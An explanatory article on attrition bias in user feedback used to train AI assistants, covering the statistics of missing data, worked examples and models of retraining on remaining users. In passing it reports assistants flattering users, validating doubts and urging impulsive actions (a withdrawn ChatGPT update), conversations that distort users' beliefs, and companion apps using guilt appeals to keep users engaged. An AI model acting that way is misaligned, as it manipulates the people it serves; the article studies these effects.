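# Attrition bias in user feedback and engagement data used to train AI assistants

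## How users who leave drop out of the training data

Attrition bias is the error that arises when the people who drop out of a data set differ, on what someone wants to measure, from those who stay. It is a familiar problem in studies that follow the same people over months or years, because some participants quit before the end. It can also affect AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which companies tune partly on users' ratings, choices between answers, return visits, complaints and whole conversations. When someone stops using an assistant, which is called attrition or churn whether or not they close their account, the company loses nearly all further data from them. If people leave because the assistant harmed them or put them off, the company tunes its next version on the reactions of people who had better experiences or minded less.

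Suppose a user named Ines asks an assistant whether she can take a cold remedy with her blood-pressure tablets, and it wrongly says she can. She thanks it, takes both, and has a bad night. The next day a pharmacist tells her that the decongestant in the remedy raises blood pressure, and she never opens the app again. The company has a short conversation that ends politely, with no rating. A user who got a correct answer to a similar question and had nothing else to ask for a while would leave much the same record.

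### How companies tune an assistant

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Post-training, the stage that uses ratings and choices between answers, then turns it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a faulty ChatGPT update, describes the usual steps of post-training. The company first trains the model to imitate example answers written by people or by existing models.

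Training an assistant by imitation has limits, and nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. So companies collect judgements of answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, adds the practical reason that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them (usually alongside other signals, for safety or correctness), and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Before release, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small, randomly chosen group of users and compares their ratings, choices and usage with those of people on the old version.

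Users supply only some of the judgements used in training. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference datasets for the most popular models, and paid annotators do not quit because an answer made them ill. The amount of user data in training therefore limits how much attrition bias can enter, and outsiders do not know that amount. EU law requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, which must disclose any training on data from user interactions, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists chats and coding sessions from people who sent feedback or otherwise agreed to the use of their data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) covers interactions with ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings. Google's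 *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists user interactions among the training data. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI states what share of its training data comes from users, or how much of it came from people who have since left. The research group AIAL, which grades these summaries from A+ to F, gave both companies' documents a D+ for usefulness in its *GPAI Training Transparency*.

### What a departed user stops supplying

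Ratings are the most visible channel. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained at Meta on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of replies received one. The team assembled a million examples from live traffic, raised the share with a heart to 10%, and labelled all the others 0. Roughly 900,000 replies therefore carried the same label, whatever the reason for the missing heart. Had Ines been using that chatbot, her last exchange could have been among them, with nothing to mark it as worse than the contented stranger's exchange about a similar question.

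A user who leaves stops rating responses, but her earlier ratings can remain in the data for years. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a retention period of five years for feedback. Anthropic also stores the entire conversation around a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. This separation protects privacy, but presumably also means that whoever trains on an old thumbs-up cannot see that the user has left.

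There is some evidence that unhappy raters are more likely to leave. Han and colleagues looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A first-day thumbs-down rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 7% lower odds of still being active, after adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts a person had sent. This is only a modest correlation, but it suggests that people who disliked the responses they got are more often missing from later ratings.

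In a side-by-side choice, the assistant shows two answers and the user picks one. Lambert notes that companies may use these choices to train the next model or only to compare existing ones, depending on the application, and that the preferred answer may not be good, since both may be wrong. A user who finds both answers useless can pick the less bad one or ignore the question, but she cannot indicate that she rejects both and is leaving. Her earlier choices stay in the data, but they only compare answers and don't record how she felt about the product.

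Data on return visits does record users who leave. If a company takes everyone who first used the assistant in a given week and counts how many came back the next day, it will count Ines once, as someone who did not, without knowing why. When the company recruits current users for an A/B test two months later, she will be in neither group. Han and colleagues name next-day return as a signal that a reward model could in principle predict, but they chose Love reactions instead and warn that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to model.

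Complaints can carry far more detail than a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a missed visit. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it may use support conversations to improve its models if the user has left training switched on. A person who complains and then leaves supplies one last, possibly very useful, record, but Ines did not write to anyone.

Companies can keep conversations for years after a user leaves. Anthropic may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years if the user has allowed training on them. OpenAI lets people opt out of training, but it may still train on a whole conversation if the user rates an answer in it. The training data can therefore include people who have left, but only from before they left. The company has no record of what happened afterwards (in Ines's case, the bad night and the pharmacist).

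Lambert explains that preference data work best when people judge answers from the model being trained or a close relative of it, though he concedes that there is little public documentation of this. If he is right, a departed user's ratings of last year's model also become less useful with each new model, even if they are kept, while the people still using the product supply new ratings.

### Silence, departure and deletion

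Most people who keep using an assistant rate almost nothing, which statisticians call nonresponse. The company still collects data on their conversations and return visits, and can survey them in the app. When users leave, which is called attrition, the company loses this data too, and the users become harder to survey. Nonresponse and attrition often go together, since someone who is losing patience with a product may well stop rating it before they stop using it.

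Users can delete all their past chats and still use the assistant daily, or leave for good without deleting anything. Deleted chats drop out of future training, but at Anthropic, for example, they remain in models the company has already trained.

In a 1970 book, the economist Albert O. Hirschman gave the standard account of how dissatisfied customers choose between exit (taking their business elsewhere) and voice (telling the firm what is wrong). Voice usually takes more time and effort. A later article, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman 1980), contrasts the rich detail of voice with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". Exit may not even reveal that customers are unhappy if they circulate among equally poor suppliers and each firm gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones. But Hirschman also expected health hazards and safety problems to provoke voice more than exit, because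 they affect the public interest, so the worst-harmed users may not always leave without complaining.

### Harm and dissatisfaction

Ines was content when she closed the app. She was harmed and dissatisfied only later, when the conversation was over and she was no longer in a position where she might have pressed a feedback button.

The number of users who leave is a poor measure of harm, because it misses people who are worse off but come back every day and includes people whom the assistant rightly refused. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them towards impulsive actions, although test users had liked it. Users may also leave in annoyance over an answer that protected them or somebody else. Han and colleagues found that their reward model sometimes penalized entirely appropriate refusals, since users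 seldom react warmly to a refusal, and that filtering the training data with a safety classifier helped only marginally.

### Three ways for data to be missing

How far missing people throw off an estimate depends on why they are missing. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 new users, or 20%, received advice that hurt them, and the company wants to find out how many did. It asks everyone still using the app a month later, when 300 people have left. For simplicity, assume all 700 remaining users answer truthfully.

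Data are missing completely at random when their absence is unrelated to anything about the person, recorded or not. Suppose the company ended a free trial for 300 accounts chosen at random. On average, 60 of them would have received harmful advice, leaving 140 among the remaining 700. The survey would still give the correct rate of 20%, but from a smaller sample.

Data are "missing at random", a confusing name, when their absence depends only on things the company has recorded for everybody. Suppose 500 users are on phones and 500 are on laptops, and 150 of the phone users and 50 of the laptop users received harmful advice. The phone app drains the battery, so 200 phone users leave, compared with 100 laptop users. On either device, people who got harmful advice are no more likely to leave than the rest. The survey now finds 130 cases among the 700 remaining users, or 18.6%. The rates within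 each device group are still correct, at 30% on phones and 10% on laptops. Since the company knows that the original users were split evenly between the two, it can average these rates to recover the true figure of 20%.

Data are missing not at random when their absence depends on the unseen value itself, even after accounting for the recorded data. Suppose 200 of 1,000 users receive harmful advice. Of those 200, 120 leave because of it, and 180 other users leave for unrelated reasons. Among the 700 who remain to be surveyed, 80 received harmful advice, or 11.4%. Weighting the responses by device does not recover the true rate of 20%, because on each device the users who stayed were less likely to have received harmful advice than those who left.

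In symbols, let *Y* be whether the advice hurt the person, *X* what the company has recorded about everyone, and *R* = 1 if the person is still there to answer. The three cases are then:

| Kind of missing data | Chance of still being there |
|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | P(*R* = 1 given *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* = 1) |
| Missing at random | P(*R* = 1 given *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* = 1 given *X*) |
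| Missing not at random | P(*R* = 1 given *X*, *Y*) still varies with *Y* |

The company has 700 answers regardless of why the other 300 people left. To rule out that they left because of the advice, it would need the 300 missing answers. Ines's answer is missing not at random, and hers is probably not the only one. Ordinary user data cannot show how many departures from real assistants resemble hers.

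Researchers have instead approached the question in several ways. Some use mathematical models in which users leave at assumed rates to work out what happens when a company keeps retraining on those who remain. The conclusions are exact, but they depend on the assumptions about why people leave. Online marketplaces can supply evidence about the behaviour these models assume, because they can randomise what customers encounter and track who stops buying, but a disappointing purchase is quite different from bad medical advice. Conversation logs do come from assistants, but, as in Ines's record, a conversation that breaks off may mean that the user gave up or that she got what she wanted. Companies have also published accounts of how they tuned their own products, but they choose what to include. A complete demonstration would have to trace a bad answer to a user's departure, and that departure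 to a measurable change in the next model. Each of these kinds of evidence covers only part of that sequence.

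## Which way the bias runs

Losing users can make an assistant look better or worse than it is, or leave the measured figure about right. Survey statisticians face the same problem when people don't answer questionnaires, and they have a short formula for the size and direction of the error.

### The covariance identity

Give each user two numbers. *Y* is whatever the company wants to average, such as how often the user approves of the assistant's answers, and *p* is the chance that the company gets to observe that user's *Y* at all. Then:

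observed mean − true mean = Cov(*p*, *Y*) / (average of *p*)

The covariance, Cov(*p*, *Y*), is positive if users who are more likely to be in the data tend to have higher values of *Y*, negative if they tend to have lower ones, and zero if there is no such tendency.

The derivation takes two steps. A user with a 50% chance of being in the data counts, on average, half as much as a user who is certain to be there, so the observed mean is the average of *p* × *Y* divided by the average of *p*. The average of a product equals the product of the two averages plus their covariance, and dividing by the average of *p* therefore leaves the true mean plus the error term above. (This is exact when every *p* is 0 or 1. Otherwise it gives approximately the error to expect, since chance also affects who turns up.)

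*Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) traces the result to a 1988 article by the survey statistician Jelke Bethlehem. Bethlehem's *Working with Response Probabilities* (2020) splits the covariance into the correlation between *p* and *Y* multiplied by their standard deviations, which measure how much each varies between people. There is no bias if *p* and *Y* are uncorrelated, or if everyone is equally likely to respond. If the correlation and standard deviations stay the same, the bias grows as the average response probability falls.

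Bethlehem derives the same formula for surveys that anyone may fill in, which are more like a thumbs-up button than random-sample surveys are. He also calculates the largest possible error. With a 60% response rate, it is about 0.8 standard deviations of *Y*. For a Dutch web survey that some 170,000 of 12.8 million adults chose to complete, it is 8.6 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question such as approval, a limit that high does not rule out any result. The Love reactions at Meta were even sparser.

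### How a worse model can win

Suppose users approve of an old model's answers 70% of the time on average, and the company has measured this correctly. The company then tries a new model on 1,000 users. Of these, 800 approve of its answers 75% of the time, but the other 200 approve only 20% of the time. The true mean is (600 + 40) / 1,000, or 64%, so the new model is worse.

If 150 of the 200 unhappy users leave before they rate anything, the company observes 600 approvals from the first group and 10 from the 50 people left in the second. The observed approval rate is 610/850, about 71.8%, so the new model wins the comparison. In the identity, the average of *p* is 0.85 and the covariance is 0.066, which gives an error of 7.8 percentage points.

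If the same 150 departures had come from both groups at the same rate (120 from the 800 and 30 from the 200), the observed mean would still have been 64%. If everyone else stays, the new model's observed mean exceeds the old model's only when more than 120 of the unhappy users leave.

Collecting more ratings can increase the bias. Suppose 300 of the 800 better-served users don't rate, in addition to the 150 unhappy users who left. The observed mean is then 385/550, or 70%. If a reminder gets all 300 to respond, the response rate rises from 55% to 85%, but the observed mean moves from 70% to 71.8%, further from the true mean. The US National Academies similarly warn that extraordinary efforts to get answers from reluctant people may increase the bias of some survey estimates.

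### Silent, angry, finished and attached users

With the same 1,000 people and the same true approval of 64%, the error can also run the other way:

| Who supplies ratings | Observed approval | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 640/1,000 = 64% | None |
| Everyone except 150 unhappy users who left silently | 610/850 = 71.8% | 7.8 points too high |
| All 200 unhappy users, on their way out, and 400 of the other 800 | 340/600 = 56.7% | 7.3 points too low |
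| Everyone except 300 better-served users who finished their task and left | 415/700 = 59.3% | 4.7 points too low |

Han and colleagues found a modest link at Meta between thumbs-down ratings and leaving, and a study at Google found a similar link between users' mood and whether they returned. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used an internal coding assistant. They used a language model to judge the mood of each message a developer sent after receiving an answer, and checked whether the developer used the assistant in the following four weeks. Those who returned had been slightly more positive (correlation 0.15). If half the developers returned, the identity puts the returners' average mood only 0.15 standard deviations above the whole group's. But the study included only people who had made more than ten requests in nine weeks, so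 it left out anyone who tried the assistant a few times and gave up. The real link between frustration and leaving could be stronger. Dissatisfied eBay buyers also often leave without complaining.

Other users complain as they leave. In early 2026, OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War set off protests. Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal with US Department of War* (2026) reports that one-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose by 775% on February 28 and by another 100% the next day. eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* reports a 295% rise in uninstalls. Neither figure shows how many of the reviewers also uninstalled the app. Still, anyone who judged ChatGPT's answers by that weekend's reviews would have rated them far too low, since the model had not changed.

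People also criticise more than they praise while they are still using a product. Nam and colleagues found negative sentiment in about 7% of messages and positive sentiment in about 1%. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) also found frequent negative feedback and little praise in two collections of chatbot conversations. Its negative category includes rephrased questions and requests for more detail, so much of it is probably not anger. Even a company that receives many complaints may not hear about every kind of harm. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a survey of ChatGPT users, found that people who submitted feedback were mostly thinking about performance, and fewer raised harmful, biased or misleading answers.

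Satisfied users may leave because they have what they came for. The best evidence comes from web search, where engineers long treated a search without clicks as a bad sign. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, used the term "good abandonment" for searches that the results page itself answered, such as a query about the weather. They sampled Google searches after which users clicked on nothing and did not search again for 24 hours. Judging from the wording of the queries alone, they estimated that an ideal results page could have answered between 19% (PCs in Japan) and 55% (phones in the United States) of these searches.

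These are upper bounds. When Li and colleagues examined the pages Google returned, the page had clearly or possibly answered 56% of those candidate searches on PCs and 70% on phones. They could not ask the searchers. *Leaving So Soon?* (2012) surveyed searchers, in some cases as they abandoned a search, and confirmed that satisfaction was a common reason. One in five abandonments was unrelated to satisfaction or dissatisfaction.

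Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, explain that the interpretation of abandoned searches changed as search engines began to give answers directly. AI assistants mostly give direct answers, so a conversation that stops is presumably at least as ambiguous as an abandoned search. However, a person who abandons a search may use the same search engine an hour later, so the search studies are better evidence about how conversations end than about why people quit a product for good. Some people surely quit satisfied, for example after an assistant has helped them through a visa application, but it would be a mistake to assume that the share is anywhere near 55%.

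The hardest users to interpret are those who are worse off but keep coming back. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude by whether they could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for instance by confirming a persecution story or scripting messages to a partner. Conversations that could do so received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had sent messages or made judgements that they appeared to regret. These lower ratings are only a partial safeguard, because users like Ines discover the harm after the conversation ends.

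High ratings do not show that these users return more often. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested attachment more directly. They adjusted a language model's internal workings to make it warmer or colder, and had 2,028 British adults talk to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same period, people became sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster with the warm versions. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. After the month of conversations, there was no discernible benefit to participants' emotional or social health.

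Because the chats were scheduled, Kirk and colleagues measured whether people wanted to return, not whether they freely chose to. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial with 981 people. Those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, after adjusting for their initial loneliness and dependence. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so growing loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more.

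The evidence on companion apps, which are designed for friendship or romance, is also mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit in which five of six apps responded to goodbyes with tactics such as guilt appeals, which increased engagement. It also describes a 21-day trial with 183 people in which word games proved more habit-forming than an AI companion. Ordinary assistants could therefore plausibly keep many users they harm, but this has not been established.

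If harmed users stay because they are attached to the assistant, the company records the harm as success, because it measures approval and return visits, and attached users approve and return often. This error comes from what the company measures, so it occurs even if no one is missing from the data. If the company could instead measure how much each user benefits, harmed users who stayed while others left would pull the observed average down and make the assistant look worse than it is.

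### Counting conversations instead of people

Companies can often average over either users or conversations. Suppose 900 users have two conversations a week and approve of 70% of them. Another 100 users, who have become attached to the assistant and are worse off for it, have ten conversations a week and approve of 90%. Average approval is 72% if each user counts once, but 77.1% if each conversation counts once, because the attached users supply 1,000 of the 2,800 conversations. The covariance identity also gives this gap, with the number of conversations per user in place of *p*.

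Counting messages can have the opposite effect. Nam and colleagues found that conversations with negative sentiment lasted about ten turns, compared with six for positive and four for neutral ones. Averaging over turns would therefore give unhappy conversations more weight than averaging over conversations would.

Heavy users also have too much influence in A/B tests that count each user once. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who each have a 50% chance of visiting on any given day. A one-day test will include about 150 people, and about two thirds of them will be daily visitors, who are only half of the user base.

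Running a test for longer reduces the bias, but slowly. Someone who visits on any given day with probability *q* has a 1 − (1 − *q*)^*k* chance of appearing within *k* days. For someone who visits about once a month, the chance of appearing in a two-week test is only 38%. Wang and colleagues show that when a product has many very light users, doubling the length of the test only halves the bias. They assume that the new version does not change how often people visit, which they say is true of most experiments in their experience. The assumption fails for an update that drives people away. For anyone who quit before the test began, *q* is zero, so a longer test will not include them.

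### How a majority can flip

Departures can also change which of two answers wins, even if no user's preferences change. Suppose an assistant has 600 newcomers and 400 programmers and shows each of them a plain explanation and a technical one. If 70% of newcomers and 30% of programmers pick the plain explanation, it wins with 420 + 120 = 540 of 1,000 choices, or 54%.

If half the newcomers have left, perhaps because earlier answers were too hard to follow, the plain explanation gets 210 + 120 = 330 of 700 choices, or 47%. It loses its majority once more than 200 newcomers leave. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) notes that developers usually combine all feedback into a single reward function for the whole population. A reward model trained on the 700 remaining choices would tend to score the technical explanation higher for everyone, including the 300 remaining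 newcomers, most of whom prefer the plain one.

### Return rates as a goal

Attrition does not bias a return rate that counts everyone who started, including Ines, because *p* is then 1 for every user and the covariance is zero. Training or selecting models for the share of users who return might therefore seem better than using ratings.

But Ines counts as the same zero as someone who has finished a visa application or someone who is protesting against a military contract. An A/B test controls for the protest, since news about the company should drive users away from both versions equally. It does not separate people who leave because an answer was bad from people who leave because it was good. *No Interaction as Indicator of Search Satisfaction* describes the same problem in controlled experiments on a search engine, where users who click on nothing may have found their answer or been shown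 a defective page.

Suppose a company tries two versions of an assistant on 1,000 new users each. With version A, 100 people leave angry and 200 leave because their problem is solved, so 70% return. With version B, 200 people leave angry, but only 50 leave with their problem solved because more people have to come back and try again. As a result, 75% return. A company that selects for return visits will release version B, even though it drives away twice as many people in anger. To avoid this mistake, it would have to find out why users left.

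## Mathematical models of retraining on the users who remain

Companies retrain their assistants repeatedly, and each new model affects which users leave next. If a model serves a group badly and some of its members leave, the company trains the next model on data from fewer of them, and that model may serve the remaining members even worse. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) modelled this loop in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, with equations that later researchers have adapted. Their motivating example was a speech recogniser that mishears people with minority accents, who then stop using it and no longer supply recordings.

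### The update equation

The users come from several groups, such as native and non-native speakers, but the company does not know who belongs to which. Time passes in rounds. In every round people use the current model, some of them leave, newcomers arrive, and the company trains a new model on whoever is there. The expected size of group *k* changes as follows:

*N*ₖ(*t* + 1) = *N*ₖ(*t*) × ν(*E*ₖ(*t*)) + *b*ₖ

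Here *N*ₖ(*t*) is the number of users in the group in round *t*, and *E*ₖ(*t*) is the current model's average error for them. The retention function ν (nu) converts this error into the share of the group that stays, which always falls as the error rises. The last term, *b*ₖ, is the number of newcomers, which is the same in every round regardless of the model's error.

Suppose ν(*E*) = 1 − *E*, so that a model that gets 20% of a group's requests wrong loses 20% of the group each round. With 100 newcomers per round, a group of 1,000 shrinks to 900, then 820, and eventually to a steady state of 500, where 100 people leave and 100 arrive each round. If the error rate were 10%, the steady state would be 1,000, so halving the error rate doubles the group's steady-state size.

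In standard training, called empirical risk minimization, the company picks the model with the lowest average error on its data. A group that supplies 5% of the data counts for 5% of that average. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) show in *When majority rules, minority loses* that if the groups are imbalanced enough, standard training can end up close to a model that has learned only the majority's traits, and learning the minority's takes extra training.

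### Why an equal start can be unstable

Suppose an assistant has a single setting for how detailed its answers are. Half the users want −1 (brief) and half want +1 (detailed), and a user's error is the squared distance between the setting and what they want. The setting with the lowest average error is 0, which gives everyone an error of 1. Hashimoto and colleagues use the same example, though theirs isn't about answer detail. They assume that a group with error *E* keeps a share *e*^(−*E*) of its users each round, which is 37% at an error of 1. If 1,000 newcomers join each group per round, both groups level off at 1,582 users each.

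Suppose that by chance 1,600 users want brief answers and 1,564 want detailed ones. The setting that is best on average moves slightly, to −0.011. The larger group's error falls to 0.977 and the smaller group's rises to 1.023, so 37.6% of the larger group and 36.0% of the smaller group stay. After the newcomers arrive, the groups number 1,602 and 1,562, and the gap has grown from 36 users to 40.

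Newcomers reduce the imbalance because they arrive in equal numbers. If people left at the same rate regardless of the error, only 37% of any gap would remain in the next round. But the shift in the setting adds another 74% of the gap, so a small imbalance grows by about a tenth each round.

Hashimoto and colleagues derive a general test for such cases. For *k* groups of equal size with equal errors, and a broad class of error measures, the balance is unstable if

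(how strongly the groups' errors react to a change in the mix) > (1 − ν) / (−ν′ / *k*)

where ν′ is the slope of the retention function. (The left side is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that records how the model, and with it each group's error, shifts with the mix.) The right side is large when many people leave each round, since newcomers then replace much of the user base, and small when retention reacts sharply to errors. In the example the left side is 4 and the right side is 2(1 − *e*⁻¹)*e*, or about 3.4. Since 4 exceeds 3.4, any imbalance grows.

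It keeps growing until the setting is nearly −1. By then, almost nobody who wants brief answers leaves, while users who want detailed answers have an error of 4, and 98% of them leave after one round. Their share of the data falls towards zero, even though 1,000 new ones try the assistant every round.

The equal split would be stable if users left more readily. If the share who stay were *e*^(−2*E*), only 14% of each group would remain after a round that began with an equal split, and a small gap between the groups would shrink by about a third each round. It would shrink because the company would be losing most of its users each round and replacing them with newcomers.

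If the error is the distance instead of its square, the best setting is whatever the larger group wants, even if that group is only slightly larger. Hashimoto and colleagues show that no retention function can stabilise the balance between the groups in that case.

They also simulated a less artificial case, in which a model sorts points on a plane into two classes and each group of users forms its own cluster of points. A single dividing line works well for both clusters, but the best line for either one is no better than chance on the other. Both groups started with 1,000 users and gained 1,000 per round, and users left in proportion to the model's mistakes. At first neither group was harder to serve, and the model was about equally accurate for both. Then random fluctuations left slightly fewer users in the right-hand cluster, and the retrained line tilted towards the left-hand one. In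 most runs, accuracy for the losing group fell rapidly after about 300 rounds, and after 500 rounds hardly any of the data came from the right-hand cluster.

### Training for the worst-served users

Hashimoto and colleagues propose to stop minimising the average. Their alternative, distributionally robust optimization (DRO), looks for the model that does best under the least favourable reweighting of the users, within limits. The company does not need to know who belongs to which group. It only has to decide how small a group it wants to protect, say 10% of users. The training then goes like this:

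1. Choose a threshold for the error.
2. Subtract the threshold from the error on each example, and count the result as zero if it is negative.
3. Square what is left and average it over all the examples.
4. Train the model to make this average as small as possible.
5. Repeat with other thresholds, and keep the one that gives the lowest worst-case error.

With a threshold of 0.5, an error of 0.3 counts as zero. An error of 0.9 counts as 0.4² = 0.16, and an error of 1.3 counts as 0.8² = 0.64, four times as much. Improving the model further for people it already serves well therefore doesn't reduce the loss.

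In symbols, the worst-case error is the smallest value, over all thresholds η, of

*C* × √(average of (error − η)₊²) + η, with *C* = √(2(1/α − 1)² + 1)

where α is the share of the smallest protected group and the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. For a group of half the users *C* is 1.7, and for a group of 10% it is 12.8. A larger *C* pushes the best threshold up, so that training concentrates on fewer and worse-served users.

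This caps the average error of every group of at least the chosen size. For each such group, one of the permitted reweightings puts all the weight on that group, so the worst-case error is at least as high as the group's own average error. If the company reduces the worst-case error to 0.3, no group of that size or larger can have an average error above 0.3.

In the example with plain distances, when only 10% of users belong to the smaller group, ordinary training gives the majority's favourite setting and DRO gives one close to the middle. In the two-cluster simulation, DRO kept accuracy at about 80%, and it got 75% of the minority's cases right even when they were only 1% of users. Hashimoto and colleagues also prove that the protection continues in later rounds if the worst-case error stays low enough and enough of the newcomers belong to each group. They concede that the condition on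 the error is hard to verify in practice.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* describes other substantial limitations of distributionally robust optimization (DRO). When errors vary a lot within a group, DRO may give extra weight to the unluckiest members of a group that is doing well on average. The people it protects may not match any recognised demographic group, so the paper considers it unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions. DRO also cannot distinguish a badly served minority from bad data, because it gives extra weight to all large errors, including those caused by random noise or deliberately misleading examples. The paper leaves open whether a method can protect unknown groups and also withstand such data.

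Attrition poses two further problems for DRO. It can only reweight users who supplied data, and the error has to be visible in that data. Ines thanked the assistant for its wrong answer about the cold remedy, so her conversation would probably look like a success, its loss would fall below the threshold, and DRO would give it no weight.

### The autocomplete study

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested DRO with people. They trained autocomplete systems, which suggested the next word based on the previous one, on 366,361 tweets that earlier researchers had sorted into African-American English and Standard American English. For each of five mixtures, ranging from 10% to 90% African-American English, they trained one system in the ordinary way and another with DRO. Then 1,000 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, each retyped ten tweets in one of the two dialects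 using one of the ten systems. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use such a system for their own writing.

For the tweets in African-American English, DRO raised median satisfaction from 3.7 with ordinary training to 4.0, and retention from 0.7 to 0.85. For the other dialect, DRO lowered both slightly. But "retention" here means a stated intention, measured by a yes to a survey question. The researchers also assigned the dialects, so workers might have been retyping tweets quite unlike their own writing. Having people use the systems over repeated rounds of retraining would have been too expensive, so the team fed the survey answers into the update equation and simulated the long run.

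With DRO, workers who retyped African-American English were unexpectedly more satisfied than those who retyped Standard American English. Their comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words. So even in this simple task, the error that the systems minimised was a slightly poor guide to what people liked.

### Fairness rules that equalise the wrong thing

A company that does know its users' groups could impose a fairness rule every time it retrains. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, using the same update equation. In their main analysis, a model accepts or rejects each person based on a score, as a lender might, and people leave more often when the model makes more mistakes about their group.

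| Rule | What the company makes equal | What happens to the mix of users |
|---|---|---|
| Same threshold | The score needed for a yes | The gap widens |
| Equal opportunity | The share of wrong yeses among people who should get a no | The gap widens |
| Statistical parity | The share of people who get a yes | The gap widens |
| Equalised loss | The overall error rate | The mix settles at that of the newcomers |

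Under the first three rules, once a group's share starts to fall, it keeps falling, because each new model is weighted further towards the larger group. The groups' shares eventually stabilize, but small differences in retention have large effects on them. If two groups gain the same number of newcomers each round, but 10% of one and 20% of the other leave, the first ends up twice as large. In some simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a group shrank to a small minority even though it gained more newcomers than the other group.

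Equalising errors works in this model because errors drive people out. If they left for some other reason, the company would have to equalise that instead. For example, an assistant that was equally accurate for everyone could still lose a larger share of one group if that group's members were leaving over refusals. Zhang and colleagues give a procedure for finding the right rule when the pattern of departures is known, but acknowledge that companies do not always know it.

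### When users can go elsewhere

The models so far drop users who leave. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) lets them move to a competitor, which improves the outcome. Each group shifts its use towards whichever service makes fewer errors for it, and each service retrains on its current users. If no group or service makes a change that raises its own average error, the total error across all users never rises. The stable outcomes are nearly always segmented, meaning each group uses only one service.

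In the example with brief and detailed answers, two companies can settle at −1 and +1, which gives every user an error of zero. With one company, the losing group had an error of 4. Dean and colleagues mention language models as a possible case, since people may send creative writing prompts to one model and homework questions to another if each is already better at those tasks.

However, a small group's error can be arbitrarily high even when the total error is as low as possible. Dean and colleagues simulated 50 groups, starting with two services and adding more. The total error fell, but some groups were worse off after a new service was added. The model also assumes that people notice which service is better for them. Ines learned from a pharmacist that one assistant was wrong, but she didn't learn whether another would have been right.

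More recent work is less optimistic about competition. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (2026) finds that standard retraining leads companies to overspecialise, because a company that trains only on its own users learns nothing about anyone else. It proposes that companies query competitors' models and train partly on their answers. In simulations, small amounts of such data closed most of the gap. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) shows that adding a model can make users worse off overall. If the new model is strong in all areas, competing platforms may converge on it, leaving people with minority tastes worse served.

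How much retraining on the remaining users matters for assistants depends on how much users' tastes differ. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates these differences from votes on Arena, where people compare answers from different models. The disagreements were large enough to change which model was best for a given user and prompt. According to the paper, if people stay with one provider anyway, the industry may concentrate on the model with the highest average appeal and neglect less common tastes. However, the votes do not distinguish lasting differences between people from one person's changing moods, and Arena's users are self-selected.

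### Remembering departed users

A company can still train on old data from users who have left. Shekhtman and Dean (2024), in *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting*, studied services that retrain on a running average of past users, in which older rounds count for less. The users in their model want a favorable decision whether or not they deserve one.

Services that retrain without data from earlier rounds can repeat the same cycle forever. For example, a bank accepts some forgeries, learns to reject them, and loses the forgers to a competitor. It then retrains on data without forgeries and starts accepting them again. If services keep any memory of earlier data, the cycle stops after a finite number of rounds, and every service correctly classifies everyone who still uses it.

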